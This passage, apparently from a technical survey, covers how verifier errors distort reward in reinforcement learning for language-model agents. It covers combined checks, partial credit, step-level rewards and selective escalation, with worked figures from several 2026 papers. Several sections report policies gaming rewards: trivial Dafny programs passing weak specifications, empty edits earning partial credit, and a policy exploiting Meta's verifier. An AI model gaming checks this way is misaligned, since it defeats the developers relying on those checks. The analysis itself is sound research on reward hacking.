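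Real rollouts revealed mistakes even in verifiers that had passed testing. The developers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks, and a language model judged the outcomes criterion by criterion. The model and the verifier disagreed on at least one criterion in 159 runs. The verifier was wrong in 76 of these, or about one in six of all runs. An automatic repair loop, which could change the verifier but not the task's goal or the recorded rollout, fixed 68 of the 76 within three rounds. On 120 other tasks with human verdicts, the verifiers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

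The model judge was useful for flagging possible mistakes, but it wasn't reliable enough to make the final decision. It matched the human verdict on 95 of those 120 tasks, while the finished verifiers matched it on 113. Comparing the judge with the verifiers also misses any mistake they share, so 76 is a minimum.

### How good is good enough?

After measuring a verifier's errors, a developer has to decide whether to use it. *SBCO* (Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier only if its precision is at least 0.80 and its recall is at least 0.55. Each verifier checks a travel plan or a shopping basket against one constraint, such as a budget. The labels used to calculate precision and recall come from the benchmark's own evaluation of a small set of earlier runs.

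Precision and recall are measured here on violations. A precision of 0.80 means that four out of five alarms are real. A recall of 0.55 means that the verifier can miss 45% of the violations, which is an FP rate of 45% on that constraint. Such a lenient floor makes sense here because the verifiers guide the repair of finished plans and do not train a model. A missed violation leaves the plan as it was, while a false alarm may lead the agent to spoil a good plan. The same verifier would be dangerous as a reward in training, since nearly half of the violations would receive full reward. Even for repair, the final travel system was much stricter than the floors and acted on explicit user requirements only when the verifier's precision was at least 0.98.

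The verifiers' accuracy varies widely between constraints. The verifiers for the total budget and for the highest-rated hotel made no errors on the labelled runs. The one for the restaurant closest to an attraction found no violations, because no field in the data gives the distance. The verifiers for superfluous items in a shopping basket flagged too many violations, and at the third difficulty level only 14% of the violations they flagged were real.

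A high score on such a test also means little if the benchmark's scoring is flawed. The main score for shopping ignores extra items. The optimiser that wrote the repair routine produced one that only adds products to the basket, which raises the score whether or not the customer wants them.

### Testing the environment as well

A verifier can apply a sensible rule and still produce useless rewards if the task is broken. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites, including shops, banks and health services, with tasks for an agent. They then searched for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that would complete each task, and found one for only 48.6% of the tasks.

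One of the impossible tasks was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The product list showed a price of $24.99, but the mouse's own page showed $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without adding anything to the stored cart. The verifier checked for an order with the status "placed", but no button on the site could create one, so it would have rejected every rollout.

The damage depends on the training algorithm. Under GRPO, an impossible task mostly wastes computation, because all its rollouts get the same reward. Zhang and colleagues used PPO, which compares each result with a learned estimate of the expected reward. If the estimate is the same for a broken shop as for a working one, it is too high for the broken shop, and the update makes sensible steps, such as adding the item to the cart, less likely.

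Zhang and colleagues repaired the sites using rule-based checks for dead links and invalid data, together with language-model checks of content, consistency and feasibility. This raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%. The rules alone reached 53.2%, because they missed faults in workflows that span several pages. The search for action sequences used to measure feasibility had also guided the repairs, so the 94.8% figure might have been too high. A separately written search program found 92.9% of tasks feasible on a held-out sample, and the researchers found 91.7% feasible when they replayed 240 tasks themselves.

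They then trained the same small policy on raw and on repaired sites and measured its success on three outside benchmarks.

| Training condition | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for completing the task | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, with extra reward for partial progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

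The middle row shows the effect of repair better than the bottom row, which also reflects a change in the reward. Repair brought clear gains on WebShop and MiniWoB++, but on WebArena the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Another experiment in the paper held the reward constant and removed only the feasibility check from the repair process. Success on held-out synthetic sites fell from 58.7% to 38.5%, which is strong evidence that impossible tasks harm training.

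Faults in a task and its verifier often need fixing together. When He and colleagues repaired tasks that had passed or failed in misleading ways, 48% to 74% of the successful repairs needed changes to two components together, depending on the pair. They did not count a higher success rate, or a better score from the revised verifier, as evidence that a repair had worked, because a verifier that had become too lenient would have produced both.

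### Rollouts from before training

All of these tests use rollouts that exist before training starts: reference solutions, mutants that somebody thought of, and attempts by earlier agents. Training changes the rollouts that the verifier checks, so the false positive rate depends on the policy as well as on the verifier.

Suppose the parser's test suite accepts one trick every time and rejects every other wrong patch. If the trick appears in one in a thousand wrong rollouts before training, the FP rate is 0.1%. A labelled sample like the one in *ARE*, with about 310 wrong rollouts, has roughly a 27% chance of containing the trick. Training rewards the trick each time it appears, which makes it more common, so the FP rate rises even though the verifier hasn't changed.

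Meta's developers didn't add a check on whether the agent's messages made sense until their policy had learned to exploit the verifier during reinforcement learning experiments.

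## Combining several checks into one reward

Developers often respond to a false positive by adding another check, as Meta's developers did. The new check is sometimes wrong too, so its effect on the reward depends on how the designer combines the results and whether the checks are wrong on the same rollouts.

### Requiring every stage to accept

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at bugs like the one in the date parser, and 300 of the patches are correct. A test suite with an FP rate of 20% and an FN rate of 5% accepts 285 correct patches and 140 wrong ones. Its precision is 67% and its J is 0.75.

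A model judge with an FP rate of 30% and an FN rate of 10% then reviews those 425 patches, and a patch earns reward only if both stages accept it. Assume for now that the two stages' errors are independent, so a wrong patch that passes the tests is no more likely than any other wrong patch to get past the judge. The FP rates then multiply, while false negatives accumulate because a correct patch has to survive both stages:

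combined FP rate = FP rate of tests × FP rate of judge

combined FN rate = 1 − (1 − FN rate of tests) × (1 − FN rate of judge)

The combined FP rate is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, and the combined FN rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. On average, the two stages accept 256.5 correct patches and 42 wrong ones. Precision rises to 86%, but J rises only to 0.795 because the judge also removes 28.5 correct patches when it removes 98 wrong ones.

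A second stage raises J if this inequality holds:

FP rate of tests × share of surviving wrong patches the judge rejects > (1 − FN rate of tests) × share of surviving correct patches the judge rejects

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. If the developer first improves the tests so that their FP rate is 10%, the left side falls to 0.07, and adding the same judge lowers J from 0.85 to 0.825. A judge that helps when the tests are weak can therefore do harm once they improve. False rejections also accumulate in long ladders, since five stages that each reject 5% of correct patches together reject about 23%.

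### Letting a later stage overturn a rejection

In an appeal, the judge reviews the 575 patches that the tests rejected, and a patch earns reward if either stage accepts it. The false negative rates now multiply, to 0.5%, while the false positive rate rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. The ladder accepts nearly every correct patch, but also 308 wrong ones. Precision falls to 49% and J to 0.555.

Appeals work well when the first stage rejects too much correct work and the second rarely accepts wrong work. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) measured two such checks on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare. A rule-based matcher accepted 38.6% of the correct answers and 1.6% of the wrong ones. A language model trained to verify answers accepted 49.5% and 6.3%. If their errors were independent, an appeal from the matcher to the model would accept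 69% of correct answers and 7.8% of wrong ones. That gives a J of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the matcher alone and 0.43 for the model alone. Requiring both to accept would give a J of 0.19. The actual gain would be smaller if the model and the matcher fail on the same unusual answer forms.

### When checks share their mistakes

Patches like the one with the 1900 mistake and a persuasive comment could pass both the tests and the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the wrong patches that passed the tests. Then 112 of them earn reward instead of 42. The judge's false-positive rate over all 700 wrong patches can still be 30%, because it may accept fewer of the patches that the tests rejected. A developer who measured the judge on a random sample wouldn't notice the higher rate among patches that passed the tests.

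| How the patch earns reward | Correct accepted (of 300) | Wrong accepted (of 700) | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accept | 285 | 140 | 67% | 0.750 |
| Judge accepts | 270 | 210 | 56% | 0.600 |
| Both accept, independent errors | 256.5 | 42 | 86% | 0.795 |
| Both accept, judge passes 80% of the tests' false positives | 256.5 | 112 | 70% | 0.695 |
| Either accepts, independent errors | 298.5 | 308 | 49% | 0.555 |

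With these shared mistakes, adding the judge to the tests lowers J but slightly raises precision. Whether the judge is worth keeping depends on which measure matters more for training. Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement, since some researchers advise prioritising precision and others advise maximising J.

Model judges share many mistakes with one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine frontier language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. Kohli then computed the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The average was 0.391. A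 standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Five judges already give 1.96, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above about 2.6.

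The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Differences in item difficulty accounted for just 6.8% of the gap between the panel and a simulated panel of independent judges. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they had the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi mention another method that did better in a different study, but nobody had tested either result in reinforcement learning.

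These judges classified short sentences and did not review agents' work. People also disagree about many items in the dataset, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a separate task, where judges chose the better of two responses, so the result isn't limited to sentence pairs.

A modest correlation between two stages' errors can cancel the benefit of the second stage. In the worked example, adding the judge lowers J if the correlation on wrong patches is above about 0.25. At 0.391, the average correlation between Kohli's judges, J would be about 0.72. Tests and a judge probably share fewer mistakes than two judges do, because the tests run the code and the judge reads it. A developer can check this by measuring the judge's FP rate on wrong patches that have already passed the tests, since those are the patches it has to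 catch.

### Partial credit for the stages reached

In the schemes described so far, a rollout earns either full reward or nothing. On a hard task, every rollout in the group often earns 0, which gives the policy no gradient. Designers therefore give partial reward for reaching an intermediate stage.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis from May 2026, combined several checks into one reward for Dafny programs. A program earned 1.0 if it built and verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Changing the specification or switching off verification also earned 0. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 618 tasks with eight attempts at each. On 265 held-out tasks, with one attempt at each, its average reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By the last checkpoint it had fallen to 0.539,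 although the training reward had risen to 0.752.

The average reward of 0.581 can include partial credit for programs that built but did not verify, so the share that verified may be below 58.1%. The thesis does not report the number of full verifications, but the reward weights give a range. The total reward at the best checkpoint was about 154 points. If none of the unverified programs built, 154 programs verified. If they all built, 142 programs verified and the other 123 contributed 12.3 points. So between 142 and 154 of the 265 programs (54% to 58%) verified, compared with at most five before training.

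By this count, partial credit supplied at most 8% of the reward at the best checkpoint. Much of the inflation came from the full-credit stage, because some specifications were too weak. One task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be at least 0, and the policy earned full reward with a program that returns 0. Another specification included a helper function that computed the required farm area, so the policy just called it. These examples come from the five held-out tasks with outputs logged in the thesis, which are too few to estimate how common such shortcuts were.

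A repeat of the experiment used 1,149 tasks that a language model had rated as faithful to their descriptions and not trivial. Held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The thesis treats the final figure as a 9.7% pass rate, but every program that builds earns 0.1, so a policy could average 0.097 without producing any program that verifies. At most 22 of the 230 programs could have verified.

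A third run used a larger model and allowed up to four attempts per task, with the verifier's error messages provided between attempts. It kept the 0.1 reward for programs that built but failed to verify. The share of held-out attempts that built rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%. After a failed first attempt, about half of the training rollouts collapsed to empty or nearly empty edits. In one logged case, the second attempt was an empty method body, which built but failed to verify and so qualified for the 0.1 reward. Several other things changed along with the attempt limit, so the run does not isolate the effect of partial credit.

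Credit for building can have a large influence even when it is set as low as 0.1, because the group-relative advantage divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. If one program in a group of eight builds and none verifies, the program that builds has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1.0. If instead one verifies, three only build and four do neither, the advantages are about 2.62, −0.20 and −0.51, so the update lowers the probability of programs that only build. Partial credit therefore has most influence on tasks that the policy cannot yet solve. This is useful if building is a step towards a solution, but harmful if the policy settles on a template.

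### When partial credit changes the best policy

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, described a form of bonus that can guide a policy without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, to represent how promising the state is. Each step then earns a bonus for the change in potential:

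bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. When we add up the discounted bonuses over a rollout, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential is 0 once a rollout has ended, the total bonus is −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent did. Every policy's score on the task therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

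Suppose the date-bug task has no discounting and starts with a potential of 0. The potential rises to 0.1 when the agent's modified parser builds and to 0.4 when it passes the visible tests, so the agent earns 0.1 and then 0.3. If a later edit breaks the build, the agent loses the 0.4, so it can't accumulate reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the code. If the agent instead stops after passing the visible tests but without a correct fix, the potential drops to 0 at the end, which cancels the 0.4 it earned.

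The Dafny reward lacks this last step, because a program that only builds keeps its 0.1. We can calculate when this makes a harmless-looking template the better choice. Let c be the partial credit, and suppose a template always earns it. An honest attempt succeeds with probability s, and with probability b it reaches only the partial stage. The template earns more on average if

c > s + c × b

If c = 0.1 and honest failures never build, the template earns a higher average reward than honest attempts on any task the policy solves less than 10% of the time. If half of the honest attempts build without verifying, the threshold drops to 5%. If every honest failure builds, the template never earns more. A policy that could solve every task would lose reward by using the template, so partial credit distorts training mainly by changing the ranking of the imperfect policies that a model can actually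 reach.

Potential-based bonuses are of little use when the training algorithm gives each rollout one total score. All rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so their total bonus is the same and subtracting the group mean removes it. The bonuses can only help an algorithm that assigns credit to each step separately.

### Scoring individual steps

Step-level checks assign credit in that way. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that can solve a puzzle to grade each move a policy makes. A move earns +1 if it is among the solver's best moves, 0 if it is legal but not among them, and −1 if it is illegal or unreadable. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the solver searches for the shortest solutions, and any move that starts one of them earns +1. In Minesweeper, it calculates the probability of a mine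 under each square using only the visible clues. In Sudoku, a legal move that contradicts the solution also earns −1.

The policy writes four responses at each position, and the update compares them with one another. The environment then plays one of the highest-scoring moves, and the process repeats at the new position. A bad move therefore scores lower than its alternatives even if the game later turns out well. Under ordinary GRPO, every move in a lost game gets the same blame.

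The table gives the percentage of games won. All the trained policies started from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Player | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, reward for winning only | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Step-level rewards | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The solver itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

The two methods used different amounts of computation over whole games, so the table does not show which is more efficient. The step-level method also steers the policy towards positions that the solver favours, which gives it an advantage beyond denser feedback. In Sokoban, rewarding steps without the four-way comparison or the steering still produced a 22.6% success rate, so step-level scores seem to account for much of the improvement.

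Yuan and colleagues also corrupted the solver's grades in Sokoban by randomly swapping +1 and 0 on legal moves. Swapping 20% of these grades, which gives the check a J of 0.6 on legal moves, reduced success from 28.4% to 14.6%. Swapping 40%, for a J of 0.2, reduced it to 16.8%. The difference between 14.6% and 16.8% is within the variation between evaluation runs.

These rewards are not potential-based, and the paper makes no general claim that they preserve the best policy. In Sokoban, a move on a longer path earns 0 even if that path also solves the puzzle. This matters little if the solver's moves are good, but most agent tasks have no solver. For customer-service tasks in the benchmark τ²-bench, the researchers instead used a stronger language model's choices as the reference actions. The success rate on held-out tasks was 46.4% for airlines, compared with 34.8% for GRPO, and 55.3% for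 retail, compared with 43.4%. In telecoms, which training did not cover, the policy solved 22.5% of tasks on an average attempt, slightly more than the untrained model's 20.2%. But it solved only 4.4% on all three attempts, compared with 7.0% for the untrained model.

### A reward model inside a rule checker's limits

A rule checker with few false positives can be combined with a more lenient learned model without letting the model overrule it. The method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, called HERO, first divides a group of responses into those that a rule-based matcher accepted and those it rejected. A reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, then ranks the responses within each set. Let s be a response's position between the lowest score in its set (0) and the highest (1). Its reward is

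rejected: −α + 2α × s

accepted: (1 − β) + 2β × s

The designer chooses α and β. If both are 0.1, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones receive rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. As long as α + β is less than 1, every accepted response receives a higher reward than every rejected one.

Tao and colleagues wanted this constraint because their reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, was unreliable at judging hard answers. At its most lenient threshold, it accepted 91.7% of the correct responses and 46.4% of the wrong ones. At its strictest, it accepted 62.4% of the correct responses and 18.1% of the wrong ones. El Mansouri and colleagues found a false positive rate of 2.0% for the same model, but they measured it on artificially corrupted answers.

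The limits restrain the reward model only in groups where the matcher accepts some responses and rejects others. Suppose the matcher accepts two of eight responses, scores are evenly spaced within each set, and α and β are 0.1. If the matcher wrongly rejected a correct answer and the reward model ranks it highest in the rejected set, its advantage rises from −0.58 with the matcher alone to −0.34, so the update still makes that answer less likely. When the matcher rejects every response, the reward model alone determines the update. With evenly spaced scores, the top response in a group of eight gets an advantage of 1.53, and reducing α doesn't change this because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion.

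HERO also multiplies each problem's rewards by a factor that ranges from 0.5, when the reward model's scores hardly vary, to 2, when they vary widely. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel this factor too, so the factor can only affect algorithms that omit the division.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, HERO scored 66.3 on problems whose answers are hard to check, compared with 57.1 for training on the matcher alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. A language-model judge graded the answers, so the scores include its errors. Still, the combined reward beat each component by more than nine points, which is good evidence that a weak check can help when a stricter one limits its influence.

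### Averaging a checklist

Some tasks consist of many small requirements. A user might ask for a summary in three bullet points that mentions Paris and avoids the word "travel". In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn each request into a checklist before training. Another model decides whether a response meets each item, and the reward is the share of items met. They call this method Soft-RLVR.

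If the reward requires every checklist item to pass, false negatives accumulate as they do in a ladder. Suppose a checklist has ten items and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the items a response meets. If the errors are independent, a perfect response passes all ten only about 60% of the time. If the reward is instead the fraction of items passed, the same response earns 0.95 on average, and its reward varies much less from one evaluation to the next.

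Averaging also lets the policy learn from poor responses. A response that meets five of the ten items earns 0.525 on average and one that meets two earns 0.27, while the strict reward would almost always give both 0. But a response that meets nine items earns 0.865 on average, only 0.085 less than a perfect one. Random verifier errors shift a response's score by about 0.07, so the policy gets a weak and noisy signal to satisfy the last requirement. Under the strict reward, the average difference between meeting nine items and meeting all ten would be 0.54.

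Dash and colleagues derive conditions under which a checklist produces an update closer to the ideal one than a single yes/no judgement of the whole response does. The ideal update rewards only complete success. For a correct response, it is enough that the verifier recognises a met item at least as often as the single judge recognises a correct response. For an incorrect response, the condition is

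(average checklist reward)² + 1 / (4 × number of items) ≤ FP rate of the single judge

If the single judge has a false-positive rate of 30%, the response that meets two of ten items satisfies the condition, since 0.27² + 0.025 is about 0.10. The response that meets nine does not, because 0.865² alone is about 0.75. Checklists therefore help most when responses are far from complete, and can mislead when the policy nearly always misses one demanding item. Adding more items reduces the second term but does not change the first.

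The derivation assumes that the verifier's errors on different items are independent. But one model judges all the items in a response, so misreading the response could cause errors on several of them. Correlated errors would reduce the benefit of averaging, just as they reduce the effective number of votes in a panel.

In experiments on instructions that a program could check, the researchers trained on the learned checklist reward and used the program only for evaluation. Scores on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, rose by up to 11.1 points. The quality of both the checklist and the verifier affected the result. These results support averaging for short written responses whose requirements are easy to separate. For the date bug, an average could give substantial reward to a tidy, well-documented patch that still crashes on 29 February, so a designer would need to make the crash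 test mandatory.

### Three verifiers for three kinds of fault

The formula for multiplying FP rates assumes that every stage checks for the same thing. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, combine verifiers that each look for a different fault. Their system generates training examples for agents that use a web browser. A strong model attempts tasks on live websites and on six simulated ones, and a recorded attempt enters the training data only if it passes all three verifiers:

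- The correctness verifier checks whether the attempt completed the task. On live websites, a group of model judges grades it step by step against a rubric and it needs a score of at least 0.8. On simulated sites, a judge examines the changes to the site's database, or the system compares the agent's answer with a stored one.
- The efficiency verifier is a model judge that looks for loops and unnecessary actions. It gives a rating from 1 to 5, and the attempt needs at least 4.
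- The critical-point verifier checks whether the agent consulted the user when it should have, for example before making a purchase or when it lacked personal details. An agent that invents an email address to finish a form fails.

Suppose an attempt books the right hotel room but never asks permission to pay. The first two verifiers don't check for this fault, so whether the attempt enters the data depends almost entirely on the third. If the third verifier misses 20% of such faults, the combined false positive rate for them is also close to 20%, however strict the other two are. False negatives still accumulate across all three. If each verifier rejects 10% of good attempts and their errors are independent, together they reject about 27%.

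Those false negatives do less harm here than they would in reinforcement learning. Awadallah and colleagues use the verifiers to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the attempts that pass. A good attempt that fails the filter is wasted, but the training doesn't make the model less likely to repeat it. Under GRPO, the same rejection would usually give the attempt a negative advantage. A strict combination of checks is therefore easier to justify for filtering data than for assigning reward.

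The resulting 9-billion-parameter agent completed 63.4% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on popular websites, compared with 34.1% for the previous 7-billion-parameter version. On WebVoyager, another web benchmark, it completed 86.6%, compared with 73.5%. A 27-billion-parameter version completed 72.3% on Online-Mind2Web and 89.3% on WebVoyager. The researchers also used a newer base model, new simulated websites and a stronger model to generate the attempts, so these gains can't be credited to the three verifiers alone.

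## When to pay for the stronger check

Combining checks is fairly simple when a developer can afford to run them all on every rollout. An engineer's review is too expensive for that, because the policy attempts each task many times and each attempt would need a separate review.

### The cost of a small run

Suppose a training run uses 1,000 bugs like the one in the date parser. The policy makes five passes through the set, with eight attempts at each bug per pass, producing 40,000 rollouts. If an engineer takes ten minutes to review a patch and earns $60 an hour, each review costs $10. Reviewing every rollout would take about 6,700 hours and cost $400,000. A model judge that costs two cents per patch could score them all for $800.

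The reviews would also hold up training. If each update uses 32 tasks, the weights can't change until 256 verdicts have arrived, which would take about 43 hours of an engineer's work. This delay would repeat for each of the run's roughly 156 updates.

The developer could have engineers review a random 5% of the rollouts, or only those the judge is uncertain about. To compare these options, suppose the judge scores each patch by estimating the probability that it is correct. Of the patches, 50% score 0.05, 20% score 0.45 and 30% score 0.95. The share of correct patches at each score equals the score, so 40% of all patches are correct. A patch that no engineer reviews earns reward if its score is above 0.5. The table assumes that the engineer's verdict is always right.

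| Patches reviewed | Reviews | Cost of reviews | FP rate | FN rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 2.5% | 28.8% | 0.69 |
| Random 5% | 2,000 | $20,000 | 2.4% | 27.3% | 0.70 |
| Random 20% | 8,000 | $80,000 | 2.0% | 23.0% | 0.75 |
| The 20% that score 0.45 | 8,000 | $80,000 | 2.5% | 6.3% | 0.91 |
| All | 40,000 | $400,000 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Reviewing a random 5% of patches hardly improves the rewards, because 95% of the judge's mistakes remain, but it is a good way to measure the judge's accuracy. The sample contains about 800 correct patches, enough to estimate the false-negative rate to within about three percentage points, and it includes patches that the judge scored with high confidence.

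Reviewing the uncertain patches improves the rewards much more than reviewing the same number at random. But it misses all 600 wrong patches that scored 0.95. High-confidence errors from an earlier stage never reach the strong check, a weakness that *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* examines.

### Accept, reject or escalate

In February 2026, Kiyani and colleagues worked out which responses are worth escalating. In their framework, a weak verifier gives each response a score between 0 and 1. A decision rule then accepts the response, rejects it or escalates it to the strong verifier, whose verdict is final. The designer chooses a penalty for each kind of mistake and looks for the rule that minimises

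cost = share escalated + (acceptance penalty × FP rate) + (rejection penalty × FN rate)

Suppose the penalties are 6 for wrong acceptance and 2 for wrong rejection, and 60% of the 40,000 patches are wrong, as in the example. The three terms have different denominators, so we convert each mistake into escalations to compare them. One escalation adds 1/40,000 to the total. One wrong acceptance, out of 24,000 wrong patches, adds 6/24,000, as much as ten escalations. One wrong rejection, out of 16,000 correct patches, adds 2/16,000, as much as five. If each review costs $10, the developer is treating a wrong acceptance as $100 of damage and a wrong rejection as $50.

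If a response with score w has a probability w of being correct, the expected cost of each action, measured in escalations, is

accept: 10 × (1 − w)

reject: 5 × w

escalate: 1

Rejecting costs less than escalating if 5w < 1, which means the score is below 0.2. Accepting costs less than escalating if 10 × (1 − w) < 1, which means the score is above 0.9. The best rule therefore rejects below 0.2, accepts above 0.9 and escalates in between. In general, the thresholds are

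lower threshold = share of responses that are correct / rejection penalty

upper threshold = 1 − share of responses that are wrong / acceptance penalty

In the example, the rule rejects the patches that score 0.05, escalates those that score 0.45 and accepts those that score 0.95. Its average loss per patch, measured in units of one escalation, is 0.475, compared with 1 for escalating every patch and 0.725 for using the judge alone.

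If the penalties for mistakes are small enough relative to the cost of the strong check, the best rule never escalates. If the strong check became ten times as expensive, for example, the penalties would fall to 0.6 and 0.2. The expected loss would then be 1 − w for accepting and 0.5w for rejecting, neither of which can exceed the cost of an escalation. The rule would accept responses that score above two-thirds and reject the rest.

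The thresholds also depend on how often the policy is wrong. If the penalties stay at 6 and 2 but only 20% of responses are wrong, the thresholds rise to 0.4 and about 0.97. They rise because the penalties apply to error rates, and each wrong acceptance raises the FP rate more when fewer responses are wrong. If a developer instead sets a fixed price for each mistake, such as $100, the thresholds don't change as the policy improves.

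### Calibration and sharpness

The derivation assumes that the weak verifier is *calibrated*, meaning that the strong check would accept 95% of the responses that score 0.95, and likewise for every other score. If only 80% of the patches that score 0.95 were correct, accepting one would cost 10 × 0.2 = 2 on average, twice as much as escalating it, but the rule would still accept it. The developer could fix this by having engineers review a sample of patches at each score and replacing the score with the share they find correct.

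A calibrated verifier can still be useless. In the example, 40% of the patches are correct, so a judge that gave every patch a score of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated, but the best rule would be to escalate every patch. Skipping some of the stronger checks also requires *sharpness*, meaning that scores are often close to 0 or 1. Sharpness without calibration is dangerous because it leads to decisions based on scores that are confident but wrong.

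Kiyani and colleagues measured both properties on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek-Chat, the weak verifier, scored them. At difficulty level 2, correct solutions scored 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.33. At level 5, the averages were 0.64 and 0.26, and many more scores fell in the uncertain middle, so the weak verifier was least useful on the hardest problems. This is a drawback for training, because problems that the policy always solves provide no gradient.

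### Selective Strong Verification

A developer usually doesn't know in advance whether a judge is calibrated or what share of responses is correct. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that learns the thresholds as verdicts arrive. The developer sets target FP and FN rates and chooses starting thresholds.

1. If the score lies between the thresholds, the algorithm escalates the response.
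2. If the score is above the upper threshold, it normally accepts the response, but it escalates a small random share.
3. If the score is below the lower threshold, it normally rejects the response, but again escalates a small random share.
4. After each strong verdict, it adjusts the thresholds.

Without the random checks, the algorithm couldn't detect its confident mistakes. If the judge scored every patch above the upper threshold, the algorithm would accept them all, never obtain a strong verdict and never move the threshold. In training, such checks could also help expose a trick that the policy has learned.

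The upper threshold moves only when the strong verifier rejects a response:

if the response scored above the threshold, raise it by step size × (1 − target) / q

otherwise, lower it by step size × target / q

Here q is the probability that the algorithm escalates that response, which is 1 for uncertain scores. Suppose the target FP rate is 5%, the step size is 0.01 and the algorithm randomly checks 10% of confident cases. If a check finds that a patch above the upper threshold is wrong, the threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.1 = 0.095. If an uncertain patch is wrong, the threshold falls by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Dividing by q makes one random check count for about ten similar patches, most of which were not checked. The rises and falls balance when the share of wrong responses scoring above the threshold equals the 5% target. The lower threshold moves in the same way when the strong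 verifier accepts a response.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each error rate is no higher than its target plus

(1 + 2s/q) / (sN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)) + ln(4/δ) / (3Nq)

where s is the step size, q is the smallest probability of a random check, and N is the number of wrong responses for the FP rate or correct responses for the FN rate. The proof makes no assumptions about the quality of the weak verifier or where the responses come from. Earlier verdicts may even affect later responses, as they do in training.

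The guarantee is loose for a small run. With 24,000 wrong patches, the settings above and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 6.6 percentage points, so a 5% target guarantees only that the FP rate stays below about 11.6%. Reducing the extra term to one point would take roughly 900,000 wrong patches. If 80% of scores are confident, the random checks also add 3,200 reviews, which cost $32,000.

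In the experiments, error rates ended much closer to their targets than the guarantee requires. With both targets at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.4%. But the guarantee and these measurements both apply to averages over all responses, so a rare trick that always passes can go unnoticed.

The savings were clearest on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat estimated the probability that each digit was right, and a program with the solution served as the strong verifier.

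| Method | Strong checks per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 5.32 | 44.2% |
| Selective, both targets 1% | 2.87 | 43.1% |
| Selective, both targets 5% | 2.06 | 42.1% |
| Selective, both targets 10% | 1.24 | 39.0% |
| Weak check only | 0 | 33.6% |

With targets of 5%, the algorithm obtained 80% of the benefit of full checking with 39% of the strong checks. The savings were smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the scores were less sharp. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy there with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when it escalated everything. The strong verifier for MATH was GPT-4o comparing the answer with a reference, so the experiment counted calls to a fairly cheap check as a stand-in for an expensive one.

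These experiments tested reasoning only at inference, without training a model on the verdicts. At inference, a wrong rejection mostly leads to another attempt, whereas under GRPO it usually makes the model less likely to repeat a correct response. The value of a strong check in training also depends on the rest of the group, because a patch gets a much larger advantage when it is the only one accepted than when it is one of several. Checking the only accepted patch could therefore prevent a larger error than checking one of several, even if their weak scores are the same. The two-threshold rule doesn't account for this because it uses only the weak score.

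### Appeals for rejected answers

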